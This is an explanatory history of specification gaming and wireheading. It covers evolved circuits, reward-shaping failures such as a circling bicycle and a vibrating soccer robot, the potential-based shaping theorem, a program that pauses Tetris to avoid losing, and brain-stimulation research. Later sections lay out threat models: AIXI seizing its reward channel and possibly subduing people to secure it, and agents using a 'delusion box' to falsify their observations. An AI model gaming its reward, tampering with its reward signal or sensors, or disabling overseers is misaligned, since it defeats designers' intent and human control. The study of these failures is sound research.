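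As with AlphaGo's unconventional move, a circuit's strangeness doesn't establish whether it is an example of specification gaming. Thompson's circuit and the radio both used electrical effects that engineers normally try to exclude, but Layzell's real oscillators were just as hard to explain. When he replaced their transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. The circuits also failed to oscillate in simulation, even when he included all the stray capacitance he expected them to have.

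The two cases differ in whether the circuits did what their designers intended. Thompson wanted an output that showed which tone was playing, and his circuit produced one. He had deliberately left out the clock and placed no limits on how the cells could do the job, so an unorthodox method was within his intentions. Layzell wanted a circuit that generated a 25-kilohertz signal, but the receivers amplified a signal generated elsewhere and would presumably have had nothing to amplify if the computers had been switched off.

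Thompson's and Layzell's fitness functions also gave partial credit in different ways. Thompson, like Layzell, needed to give partial credit, since his earlier attempts had failed when he checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold. But a circuit could reach his top score only by doing the actual task, which was to hold the output high for one tone and low for the other. Layzell's circuits could score points for signal strength without oscillating. He could have caught the receivers by judging the final circuits more strictly than the evolving ones, since the 100-millivolt minimum that the successful oscillators met would have excluded all the receivers.

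The verdicts could be reversed if the intentions were different. If Thompson had wanted a part for a million telephones, his circuit would have been a failure despite its excellent score, because it worked perfectly only over a range of 10 degrees and relied on the quirks of one piece of silicon. He called this over-specialization the outstanding problem with his approach. Bird and Layzell presented the radio as an achievement because they were interested in how organisms evolve new senses, and the circuit had acquired a sensor nobody had designed. They knew of only one earlier device that had done this, an electrochemical one that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. It grew iron threads in a dish of solution, and Pask trained it to tell a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one.

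A weakness of a test based on intention is that a researcher who likes a surprising result can decide afterwards that it was part of the aim. Thompson and Layzell both had a definite function in mind before they began, so the classification is fairly secure here. It is much less secure when a designer had only a vague idea of what would count as success.

### Effects that nobody had listed

Before the circuits that used radio waves, Layzell had produced some that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was measuring them with. They had evolved to depend on the faint electrical path to 0 volts that the oscilloscope provided. He checked this in a simulation with a resistance in place of the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked.

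Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply. When Layzell loaded the same circuit again, it worked whether the iron was on or off. But it failed if he loaded it by setting the switches in a different order, so it seems to have depended on some leftover charge that only one order produced.

Bird and Layzell concluded that evolution on unconstrained hardware can exploit any physical characteristic that influences a circuit's behavior. They argued that evolution in simulation can't do this in practice, because the programmer has to specify in advance how a candidate can interact with its surroundings. This overstates the contrast a little, since evolution reportedly exploited a numerical overflow in Feldt's brake simulation that nobody had meant to provide. Still, a determined person can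 search a simulator for faults because it is a finite program, whereas nobody can list every physical effect in a room. Any of those effects could become part of a solution if it changes the score and the algorithm can reach it by small steps. The evidence comes mainly from a few experiments at one university, though the chips that Whitley and colleagues used showed the same dependence on temperature and on the individual device.

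As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing each candidate circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages, and scoring it on all of them together. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would then lose points on the others. Ofria had used the same idea when he randomized the inputs in his test environment. This approach works only for conditions that the designer thinks to vary, and Thompson acknowledged that he couldn't expose a circuit to every combination of conditions.

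Davidson asked other researchers in 1997 whether anybody should trust such circuits. Inman Harvey, who worked at Sussex with Thompson, wondered how acceptable a safety-critical part would be if nobody knew how it worked. Pierre Marchal, of the Swiss Centre for Electronics and Microtechnology, wasn't worried, because engineers never test every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either. If a problem appeared, engineers could add a constraint to the fitness test and evolve a better circuit. Both men thought exhaustive testing under all likely conditions would be enough, whatever went on inside the chip. Layzell's results make that look optimistic, because a test engineer would probably vary the temperature and supply voltage but would have little reason to unplug a soldering iron on the next bench.

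## Reward shaping errors in early reinforcement learning, 1998 to 2013

Designers of reinforcement-learning agents often have to give partial credit, as Feldt and Layzell did. Suppose an agent has to make 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row to reach a goal, and gets a reward only when it arrives. If it chooses at random, it will succeed about once in a million attempts, and until then it has no reward to learn from.

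*Reward shaping* means adding smaller rewards for progress, such as one for each step toward the goal. Researchers borrowed the idea from behavioral psychology, where a trainer rewards an animal for rough approximations of a trick before it can do the whole thing. Shaping often works, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) counts the video game Dota 2 among the successes. But the extra rewards are proxies, and an agent may find a way to collect them without ever reaching the goal.

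### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal a kilometer away. They counted balancing as learned once the agent could stay up for 1,000 seconds. A beginner that keeps falling over has almost no chance of reaching the goal by accident, so it was natural to reward progress toward it.

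In the bicycle experiment, the agent learned to ride in circles. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the experiment for the risk that an agent will circle forever, collecting rewards for "making progress" without reaching the goal. For circling to yield a net reward, any penalty for riding away from the goal must have been smaller than the reward for riding toward it.

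The soccer robot is a similar case. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* attributes the story to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Russell had also co-written the textbook that describes the dirt-collecting robot. The designers rewarded the soccer robot for touching the ball, presumably because a player must touch the ball to score. The robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate so that it touched the ball repeatedly.

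Both cases are reward gaming. The bicycle, for instance, really did move closer to its goal during half of every circle.

### A bonus that cannot pay for going in circles

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the *optimal policy*, the behavior with the highest expected total reward.

Their solution uses a *potential function*, written Φ, which assigns a number to every state the agent can be in. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises as the bicycle gets closer. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the potential to a topographic map that guides the agent toward the peaks. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

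F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it climbs and pays when it descends.

The proof consists mostly of cancellation. *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on chip design that uses this kind of shaping, writes it out in full. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With each later reward discounted by one more factor of γ, the extra rewards add up to

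[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). This is a telescoping sum, and after T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took in between.

If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks toward zero as T grows. The discounted shaping rewards then sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping adds this same amount to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies does not change.

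### The bicycle in numbers

Suppose the bicycle rides a loop of ten steps, five toward the goal and five away. The designer gives 1 point for each step closer and nothing for a step away, so each lap earns 5 points, and the number of laps is unlimited. If the goal is 100 steps away and worth 1,000 points, riding straight there earns 1,100 points without discounting. Riding the loop earns more than that by the end of the 221st lap.

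If the potential is instead minus the number of steps to the goal, still without discounting, a step closer earns 1 point and a step away loses 1 point, so a lap earns 0. The designer's mistake was rewarding steps toward the goal without penalizing steps away from it.

Discounting changes the numbers but not the conclusion. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes the circling bicycle's reward as infinite, which can be right only if the agent doesn't discount. The table gives the extra reward at γ = 0.99 for a bicycle that starts 20 steps from the goal, where the potential is zero.

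| What the bicycle does | Total at 1 point per step closer | Total with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Rides straight to the goal | 18.2 | 20 |
| Rides one loop, then straight to the goal | 21.4 | 20 |
| Rides the loop for ever | 51.3 | 20 |

With the simple bonus, looping forever earns almost three times as much as reaching the goal. The potential gives all three routes the same bonus, so the best route depends on the reward for reaching the goal. If that reward is 10 points, it is worth about 8.3 after discounting, which makes riding straight to the goal the best of the three.

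The designer could also have kept the simple bonus and made the goal worth more. In this example, a goal worth more than about 40 points makes the straight ride better than the loop. But the agent comes across the loop almost at once and learns the goal's value only by reaching it, so it may well settle into circling first.

The same approach works for the soccer robot. Let the potential be 1 when the robot is touching the ball and 0 when it isn't. Without discounting, the robot gains 1 point each time it makes contact and loses 1 point each time it separates, so vibrating earns nothing overall. The robot still gets a signal that the ball is worth approaching.

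### What "necessary" means in the theorem

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated machine learning, restates the result: if no potential function can produce a given bonus, then there is some task, with its own transition rules and reward, in which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. The proof does not show that such a bonus does harm in every task.

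A bonus of another form is unsafe if the designer knows nothing about the task, but it may be harmless in a particular task. For example, giving the bicycle a point for every step closer to the goal does no harm on a one-way track, where it can't turn round and collect points for the same progress twice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later extended the result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

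According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the original guarantee holds for tasks that never end or that finish in a resting state. The end of an attempt matters because of the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T). If a fall ends the ride and the fallen bicycle keeps the potential of the spot where it lies, this term makes a fall near the goal better than a fall far from it, even if the original reward treated all falls alike. Giving every final state a potential of zero removes the difference.

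The original theorem also requires the potential to stay fixed during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that in current systems the guidance often changes as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that vary with time. Harutyunyan and colleagues knew the theorem well but misapplied it in a 2015 method for converting any bonus into potential-based form. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the optimal policy, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* recounts.

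Even a correct potential doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn faster, or that it will find the optimal policy in the time available. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2003 result that helps explain why. Shaping with a potential over states and actions is equivalent to using that potential as the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. The agent can correct wrong estimates through experience, but that takes time. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a test on a humanoid robot, potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally. Its main advantage was that the results depended much less on how large the designer made the extra rewards.

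### The theorem and the question of priority

In the abstract of their 1999 paper, Ng and colleagues attributed some "well-known 'bugs'" in reward shaping to rewards that weren't based on a potential. People in the field therefore already knew about such failures and thought of them as bugs, much as Sims and Lenat had. Ng and colleagues identified what the faulty bonuses had in common, rather than only fixing individual cases, and gave a rule for writing safe ones in any task of the kind the paper covered.

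General conclusions like this are hard to find in the evolutionary work of the same period. The repairs that Sims and Krčah made didn't help later researchers avoid different exploits. The conclusion also gave one part of the problem a mathematical treatment 17 years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

The theorem only ensures that rewards added to help the agent do not distort the designer's stated objective. If that objective is wrong, potential-based shaping will preserve a bad optimal policy. It would not have helped with the boat-racing game in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), where the fault lay in the main reward, or with the textbook's cleaning robot, whose main reward was for collecting dirt.

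Faults in the main reward seem to be common. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight simple checks for reward functions, applied them to published work on self-driving cars, and found flaws in nearly all of it. Their sample covers only one application, but researchers in that area have good reason to be careful.

### A program that paused Tetris

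In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy VII tried to avoid writing an objective. His paper *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that infers what counts as winning from a brief demonstration of a person playing a Nintendo game, then plays the game itself. He presented it on April 1 at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer-science conference, with a disclaimer that the work was "100% real".

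The Nintendo console has only 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory. Games store values such as the player's position, score and remaining lives at fixed places in it. Murphy assumed that winning always means some of these numbers go up, and he ignored the picture and sound.

A single number doesn't always track a player's progress. In Super Mario Bros., for example, the level number falls when the player advances from World 1-4 to World 2-1. Murphy therefore used lexicographic orderings, in which the program compares the first numbers of two lists and looks at the second numbers only if the first are equal. World 2-1 then ranks above World 1-4.

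His program searched the recording for lists of memory locations whose values, compared in order, never decreased. It searched the whole recording, tenths of it, and evenly spaced frames, because a player who is doing well may still have to step back to get around an obstacle. It then gave each ordering a weight.

Murphy calculated an ordering's weight by adding up its rises and falls from one frame to the next. The intermediate values cancel, as they do in the proof of the shaping theorem, so the weight is the last value minus the first. An early version of his code counted the first value as a rise from zero, which gave credit to orderings that started high and did not rise. He had spent a lot of time adjusting the search before he noticed the error while writing the paper. Correcting it improved the program's play enormously.

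The playing program, playfun, searched for good moves rather than learning them by reinforcement. It ran the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save and restore the game at any moment. Playfun kept about 40 possible futures, each a sequence of button presses lasting up to 800 frames, or 13 seconds, and built mainly from short pieces of the human player's input. At each turn it tried various ways of playing the next ten frames, followed each with the 40 futures, and chose the ten frames that led to the best results according to the weighted orderings.

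The method worked well on the first level of Super Mario Bros., which Murphy had used to develop it. In Tetris, where the player packs falling pieces into complete rows, playfun placed pieces worse than random and didn't complete a single row. Murphy suspected that the few points the game awards for placing a piece counted as progress, so the program stacked pieces as fast as it could. When the screen was nearly full and the next piece would have ended the game, playfun paused and never resumed.

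Playfun could pause the game only because Murphy had pressed the start button to get through the menus while recording, and the same button pauses the game. Murphy explained why a pause might score well when discussing another game, Bubble Bobble, where playfun also paused when things looked bad. He thought a paused game probably registered as modest progress because some numbers in memory kept rising, such as the one that tracks the position in the music. The objectives for Tetris seem to have included frame counters, which rose smoothly throughout the recording. If a counter of this kind kept running during the pause, playfun would still have scored the paused game as progress.

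The timing of the pause also makes sense, because Playfun could look at most 13 seconds ahead, so a loss affected its choices only when it was close. At that point, continuing the game presumably reset the score and other numbers, while pausing left them unchanged. Playfun needed no concept of losing, and no preference about it beyond the orderings.

The error came from the recording of human play, in which the frame counter and the score rise together and nothing shows which of them matters. This is another example of Goodhart's law, though here a program chose the measure. Ng and colleagues' theorem does not help here, because Murphy's program had no correct reward to preserve. The objective also missed things that mattered. In The Karate Kid, the player wins by reducing the opponent's health, but Murphy's orderings could only reward numbers that went up.

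The Tetris result comes from a single run with settings tuned for Super Mario Bros., so it is weak evidence of how often such a program would pause. Pausing helped playfun in Bubble Bobble, where it waited for about a thousand frames while its set of futures changed, then resumed when it found a good one and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy was therefore reluctant to ban the start button. A ban would not have fixed the objective, because during development the program had sometimes got stuck pressing no buttons, which also let the counters rise. If the button had been banned in Tetris, however, the pieces would have kept falling and the program would have lost.

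## Wireheading from brain stimulation to artificial agents, 1954 to 2014

Ng and colleagues' theorem covers how a designer should calculate extra rewards, and it assumes that the agent can't tamper with the reward signal itself. The idea that an agent might do so began with animals. *Wireheading* first meant stimulating a brain's reward system directly, usually through an implanted electrode. Writers on AI later used the word for a machine that takes control of its own reward signal, and by 2014 they disagreed about whether a very capable machine would do this.

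### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In late 1953 James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, was sending small currents into the brain of a rat that could walk freely around an open area. According to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan review from the mid-1960s, the experimenter applied the current whenever the rat approached one corner, more or less expecting it to stay away, but the rat kept going back. X-ray images suggested that the electrode's tip was in or near the septal area, toward the front of the brain, though *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) says nobody definitively verified this.

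Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves. Their 1954 paper, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported on 15 rats with electrodes at various sites. Each rat spent three hours a day in a box with a lever that delivered the current, followed by 30 minutes in which the lever did nothing. The measure was the percentage of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed the lever at least once (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). The table gives some of the results, from SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*.

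| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a press, current on | Intervals with a press, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The last two rats pressed the lever only when the current was off, so the current there was probably unpleasant. Most sites were tested in only one or two rats, too few to map the brain. But the contrast at the septal area was large in all four rats, and Olds and Milner called the control this reward gave them over an animal's behavior "extreme". The percentages don't show how fast the rats pressed, because a rat that pressed once every 30 seconds would already score 100 percent.

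Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported hourly pressing rates from similar experiments with a pedal. With no current, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, the rate reached 7,000 an hour at one site in the midbrain. It was often around 5,000 at the back of the hypothalamus, a region that helps regulate hunger and other drives, and about 200 at the front of the forebrain.

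Olds used a maze to test whether such fast pressing was a compulsion brought on by a small box. Two groups of rats went 24 hours without food, and then one group ran the maze for food and the other for stimulation. The stimulation group learned almost as fast as the food group and ended up running just as fast. Their first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, averaged over 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds on day four, so they evidently remembered the reward and were heading for it.

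In another experiment, rats had to cross an electrified grid after every three stimulations to get three more. Well-fed rats endured more painful shocks for stimulation than hungry rats did for food.

### Food, sleep and the starving rat

One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, stimulated itself by pressing a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate when it woke. Popular accounts go beyond what the experiments support and say that the rat pressed until it died. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), writes that self-stimulation displaced all the rat's interest in food, water, sleep and sex and led to an early death.

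The effect also depended heavily on where the electrode was. A rat with a septal electrode pressed the pedal 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had access all day. Olds called this genuine satiation, and he saw nothing like it with electrodes in the hypothalamus. Yampolskiy's statement that the appetite for direct stimulation appears to be insatiable is therefore wrong for the septal area, the site that made the 1954 paper famous.

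Olds's comparisons with food used separate groups of animals, so no rat had to choose between the two rewards. Routtenberg and Lindy set up a direct choice in 1965. Their rats had one hour a day in a box with two levers, one for food and one for stimulation, and got no other food. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they ate too little to survive, while rats with septal electrodes ate enough. *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022) also describes rats preferring stimulation to food and water. The one-hour limit helped cause the starvation in the 1965 experiment, since a rat with food available all day could press for hours and still eat.

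### Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in patients' brains in 1950. In 1963 he described two men who could stimulate several sites in their own brains by pressing buttons on a portable device. One had narcolepsy and favored a button connected to the septal area. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, and that he sometimes pressed it frantically to try to reach one, but he never did. The other man had epilepsy. The button he pressed most made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, and he kept pressing it to bring the memory into focus, which frustrated him.

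In 1972 Charles Moan and Heath reported on a gay man, known as patient B-19, whose sexual orientation they were trying to change. He pressed his button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him. As part of the treatment they arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute.

Heath's experiments were ethically objectionable because he put seriously ill people through brain surgery with uncertain benefits, and he treated B-19 partly for homosexuality, as if it were a disorder. The patients also depended on the doctors who were experimenting on them, so they may not have been able to consent or refuse freely.

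That dependence weakens the evidence too, because the patients were describing their feelings to the people in charge of their care. There were few patients, and their illnesses could have affected their responses. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* noted that subjective reports from patients had "not been extensive". It mentions "extreme euphoria" at some sites, and says that several patients with electrodes elsewhere expressed a desire to marry the investigator. Yampolskiy calls Heath's 1963 work successful wireheading in humans, and both men did press their buttons a great deal, but neither seems to have simply enjoyed it.

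### Wanting without liking

A count of lever presses shows how hard an animal works for something, not whether the animal enjoys it. Many people still took the rats' pressing as a sign of pleasure. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, writes that Olds and Milner "brought pleasure into the brain".

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, found a way to measure *liking* and *wanting* separately. Rats lick their lips and put out their tongues when they taste something sweet, and gape when they taste something bitter. Human infants react in much the same way. Berridge measured liking by these reactions, and wanting by an animal's effort to get the food.

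In 1989 Berridge and his colleagues reported on rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of the brain involved in reward. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that many researchers had linked to pleasure. The rats no longer ate on their own, but they still reacted normally to sugar placed in their mouths, so they still liked sugar even though they no longer wanted to eat. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested the reverse case, using electrodes in the hypothalamus to make rats eat. While the current was on, the rats ate eagerly but showed no extra liking for sugar, and if anything they reacted as though it tasted worse.

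A rat that presses thousands of times an hour may therefore want the next pulse intensely without getting much pleasure from the last one. The same could be true of Heath's patients, who described pursuing something that never quite arrived. Some people did report euphoria, however, so stimulation may sometimes be pleasant.

This removes one objection to the analogy with machines. A reinforcement-learning agent's training or planning increases a number, and the agent doesn't have to feel anything for that to happen. Yampolskiy, who knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure, warned against equating the two cases. But if the rat's behavior doesn't depend on pleasure either, a machine without feelings could still behave like the rat.

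But an agent that maximizes a total has no reason to stop while it can still make the total larger or more secure. The distinction therefore also undermines the idea that a wireheaded machine would be harmless because it would be content and stop acting.

The analogy is also weaker for advanced AI, where the worry is that an agent could work out in advance that tampering would increase its reward. The experimenters installed the wire, and the rat found out what the pedal did by stepping on it. A simple learning agent likewise can't learn to tamper with its reward until it has happened to try.

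### From a detective story to AIXI

The word "wireheading" came from science fiction. In Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy*, first published in 1969 under another title, a detective finds an old friend dead in a locked apartment with a device plugged into his head. The friend apparently starved while using it to stimulate the pleasure center of his brain. Niven called people who use such devices wireheads. Spider Robinson used the same idea in his 1982 novel *Mindkiller*.

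People discussing AI online were using the word by the early 2000s, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used it in a 2008 conference paper. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls Olds and Milner's article "the original wireheading paper", although that article is 15 years older than Niven's story.

By 2005 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had applied the idea to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an optimal reinforcement-learning agent. AIXI predicts the results of its actions using every computable explanation of its observations, giving more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build it, because the calculation would never finish, but it describes reward maximization with no limit on intelligence.

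Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would seize its reward channel. Suppose an operator sends AIXI a 1 for every minute of work the operator approves of and a 0 for every other minute. If the operator approves of 54 minutes in every hour, 1,000 hours of honest work yields 54,000 points. If AIXI takes over the channel and holds it at 1, the same period yields 60,000. AIXI's definition does not specify that the 1s are supposed to represent the operator's approval.

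Suppose also that an operator who catches AIXI trying to seize the line will switch it off, leaving it with nothing. Seizing the line is then better only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. Below that, AIXI works honestly, but its good behavior is no evidence of what it would do with better odds. It could improve its odds by making sure that nobody can interfere. Yampolskiy's survey, citing a 2011 paper by Yudkowsky, describes this scenario, in which a system might subdue or kill people to secure its reward channel while doing exactly what its programmers told it to do.

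Niven's wirehead is a danger only to himself, but an agent that plans ahead would take care of its power supply, because it can't collect reward without power. This reasoning applies only to a very capable planner. A weak program that found a way to set its own reward might well do that and ignore everything else.

### The chess machine's counter

In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain tendencies, including protecting their utility functions. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome based on how good the agent considers it. Omohundro compared wireheading to counterfeiting money, because a forger gets money without producing anything of value.

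His example is a machine whose utility is the number of chess games it will win in the future. It keeps a count of its wins in memory. Suppose it can spend a year playing, which would bring 100 wins, or overwrite the counter with 1,000,000 and win nothing. Before acting, it uses its model of the world to predict the result of each option, and it chooses to play because that wins more games. It also has a reason to guard the counter, because a future version of itself that spent its time increasing the count instead of playing would win fewer games.

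If the machine's utility were the number in the counter, the same procedure would lead it to overwrite that number, since 1,000,000 is more than 100. The two machines can be equally intelligent and make all the same predictions, but they choose differently because one's goal refers to the world and the other's refers to a signal.

Omohundro stated that his conclusion depends on the machine's internal model representing "games of chess" and "winning" correctly. If the model defines winning by the counter, the machine again maximizes the signal.

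### The dispute that Yampolskiy surveyed

By the time Yampolskiy wrote, several researchers agreed with Omohundro that an agent able to foresee the results of changing itself would refuse to wirehead. Yudkowsky gave the best-known illustration, though his argument about AIXI might seem to contradict this view. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built the same principle into his Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful according to its current utility function.

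Yudkowsky's two arguments are consistent. Gandhi judges the pill by his present goals. AIXI also judges everything by its present goal, a large total in the reward channel, so it would presumably refuse a pill that made it care about chess.

Daniel Dewey gave a more detailed version of the argument in 2011. His agent applies a utility function to its whole history of actions and observations instead of receiving rewards, and picks the action with the highest expected utility under its current function. Rewriting that function would score badly under the current one because the future agent would pursue something else. Falsifying its own memories would also score badly. Dewey argued that if the agent tampered with its sensors, its history would contain evidence of the tampering, and a "properly designed" function would then discount the readings.

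The argument about sensors is the weakest of the three because it depends on the function being "properly designed". A function that took every reading at face value would favor the altered sensor, just as the cleaning robot's points favored setting its dirt sensor to 200 grams. Dewey's agent also shows that a utility function can be calculated from observations without rewarding self-deception, if it treats them as evidence about the world and not as the goal.

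Yampolskiy concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability. One of his reasons was that no agent can predict perfectly. If a machine judged proposed changes to itself with 99 percent accuracy and made trillions of decisions a second, it would go wrong as soon as it was turned on.

The arithmetic is right if errors are independent, and such an agent has only a 37 percent chance of making 100 such judgments without a mistake. But very few of a machine's decisions need to be about rewriting its own goals, and an agent that knows its predictions are fallible can leave its goals alone unless the case for a change is overwhelming. Many mistakes would also be rejections of harmless changes. Still, the objection shows that "would choose not to wirehead" is a weaker claim than "will never wirehead".

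Yampolskiy also suggested that a machine that fully understood its own design might realize that its real purpose was to fulfill goals in general, and swap its goal for an easier one. This is less convincing, because Omohundro's chess machine has no goal of fulfilling goals. Switching to an easier goal would mean winning fewer games, which is worse by its present utility function, so it would reject the change for the same reason that it leaves the counter alone.

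The safeguards proposed for agents that do pursue the signal also had weaknesses. Lenat had moved part of Eurisko's code out of the program's reach, and Yampolskiy thought that hiding or hardwiring a reward function would probably work for early systems. He expected a superintelligent system to break the protection, get help from a third party, or influence its designers. Competition might eliminate machines that wirehead, because they would stop improving, but a single dominant machine would have no competitors. There was almost no evidence to test these predictions against at the time, and Yampolskiy's only two historical examples of machine wireheading both came from Eurisko.

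Researchers on both sides also appealed to human behavior. Hibbard wrote that he avoided becoming a methamphetamine addict because he could predict, from his model of the world, that addiction would make him stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cared about both now. Yampolskiy argued that some people do take drugs because people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily. He cited a finding that more intelligent people are more likely to experiment with drugs, which is thin support for such a broad claim. Berridge's work suggests another explanation, that a person can foresee the harm, get little pleasure from the drug and still want it badly. People therefore don't behave like either of Omohundro's chess machines, and they are a poor guide to what a machine with a single utility function would do.

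An agent whose utility function refers to the world avoids the direct incentive to wirehead, but someone still has to specify what it should value. Hibbard acknowledged in 2011 that such a function can't be expressed simply in mathematics, and he later added that the agent needs an accurate model of its environment. Yampolskiy agreed that it wasn't obvious how to tie a utility function to the real world. He also warned that a machine that doesn't pursue its reward signal could still take its instructions too literally. For example, if told to make all people happy, it might surgically fix a permanent smile on every face because happy people smile.

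## The delusion box and formal models of corrupted reward, 2011 to 2017

Much of the dispute over wireheading relied on informal examples, such as Gandhi's pill and the chess machine's counter. In 2011 the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave the problem a mathematical form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They described an idealized agent with a device that can rewrite whatever the agent observes, and asked which goals would lead the agent to use it. Other researchers then designed agents that were supposed to leave the device alone. By 2017 they had a general model of rewards that can be wrong for any reason. Nearly all of these results concern ideal agents, and researchers disagree about how much they reveal about the agents people actually train.

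### AIXI and the box

The explanations AIXI considers are computer programs that take actions as input and produce observations as output. It gives an n-bit program a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. After each observation, AIXI discards every program that would have produced a different one and bases its predictions on the rest.

Ring and Orseau used a more general agent of the same kind. If h is the history of actions and observations so far, the agent values it at

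v(h) = w·u(h) + maxₐ v(ha),

where u(h) is the utility of the history, a number from 0 to 1, and w is the weight the agent puts on that moment. The last term is the value of the best next action. The value of an action a is an average over the observations o that might follow it,

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao),

where ρ(o | ha) is the probability that the agent gives to each one. The two equations refer to each other, so the agent in effect looks ahead through every sequence of actions and observations, and then takes the action with the highest value. AIXI is the special case in which the utility is the latest reward and the probabilities come from program length.

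The agent's utility depends only on the history h, which contains what the agent observed but not what caused it. The *delusion box* lets the agent exploit this by altering its own observations. The box sits between the environment and the agent, and it transforms each observation using a small program that the agent supplies as part of each action. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can write a program that produces any observation. Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had already explored enough to be confident that the box existed.

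### What four agents do with it

The *reinforcement-learning agent* takes the latest reward as its utility. The reward is part of the observation, so the agent can use the box to replace it with 1, the maximum, at every step. Suppose the agent assigns probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of r without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P·r + (1 − P), because the reward could be as high as 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.6, this threshold is about 71 percent.

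The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal. It can get this only once, and each step of delay halves the value. The agent can program the box to output the shortest series of observations that counts as success. A robot with the goal of making coffee, for example, could have the box show it a full cup. If three observations are enough and the real task takes ten steps, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1 percent.

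The *prediction-seeking agent* scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It can predict the output of a program it wrote more easily than it can predict the real world, so it programs the box to produce something simple, such as an endless row of zeros.

The *knowledge-seeking agent* gains utility by ruling out possible worlds. It already knows what its own program in the box will output, so watching that output rules out nothing and keeps it from learning about the environment. This gives it a reason to stop using the box. Ring and Orseau argued this for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and expected the learning version to behave similarly. They called such results "statements" and "arguments" because they weren't complete proofs.

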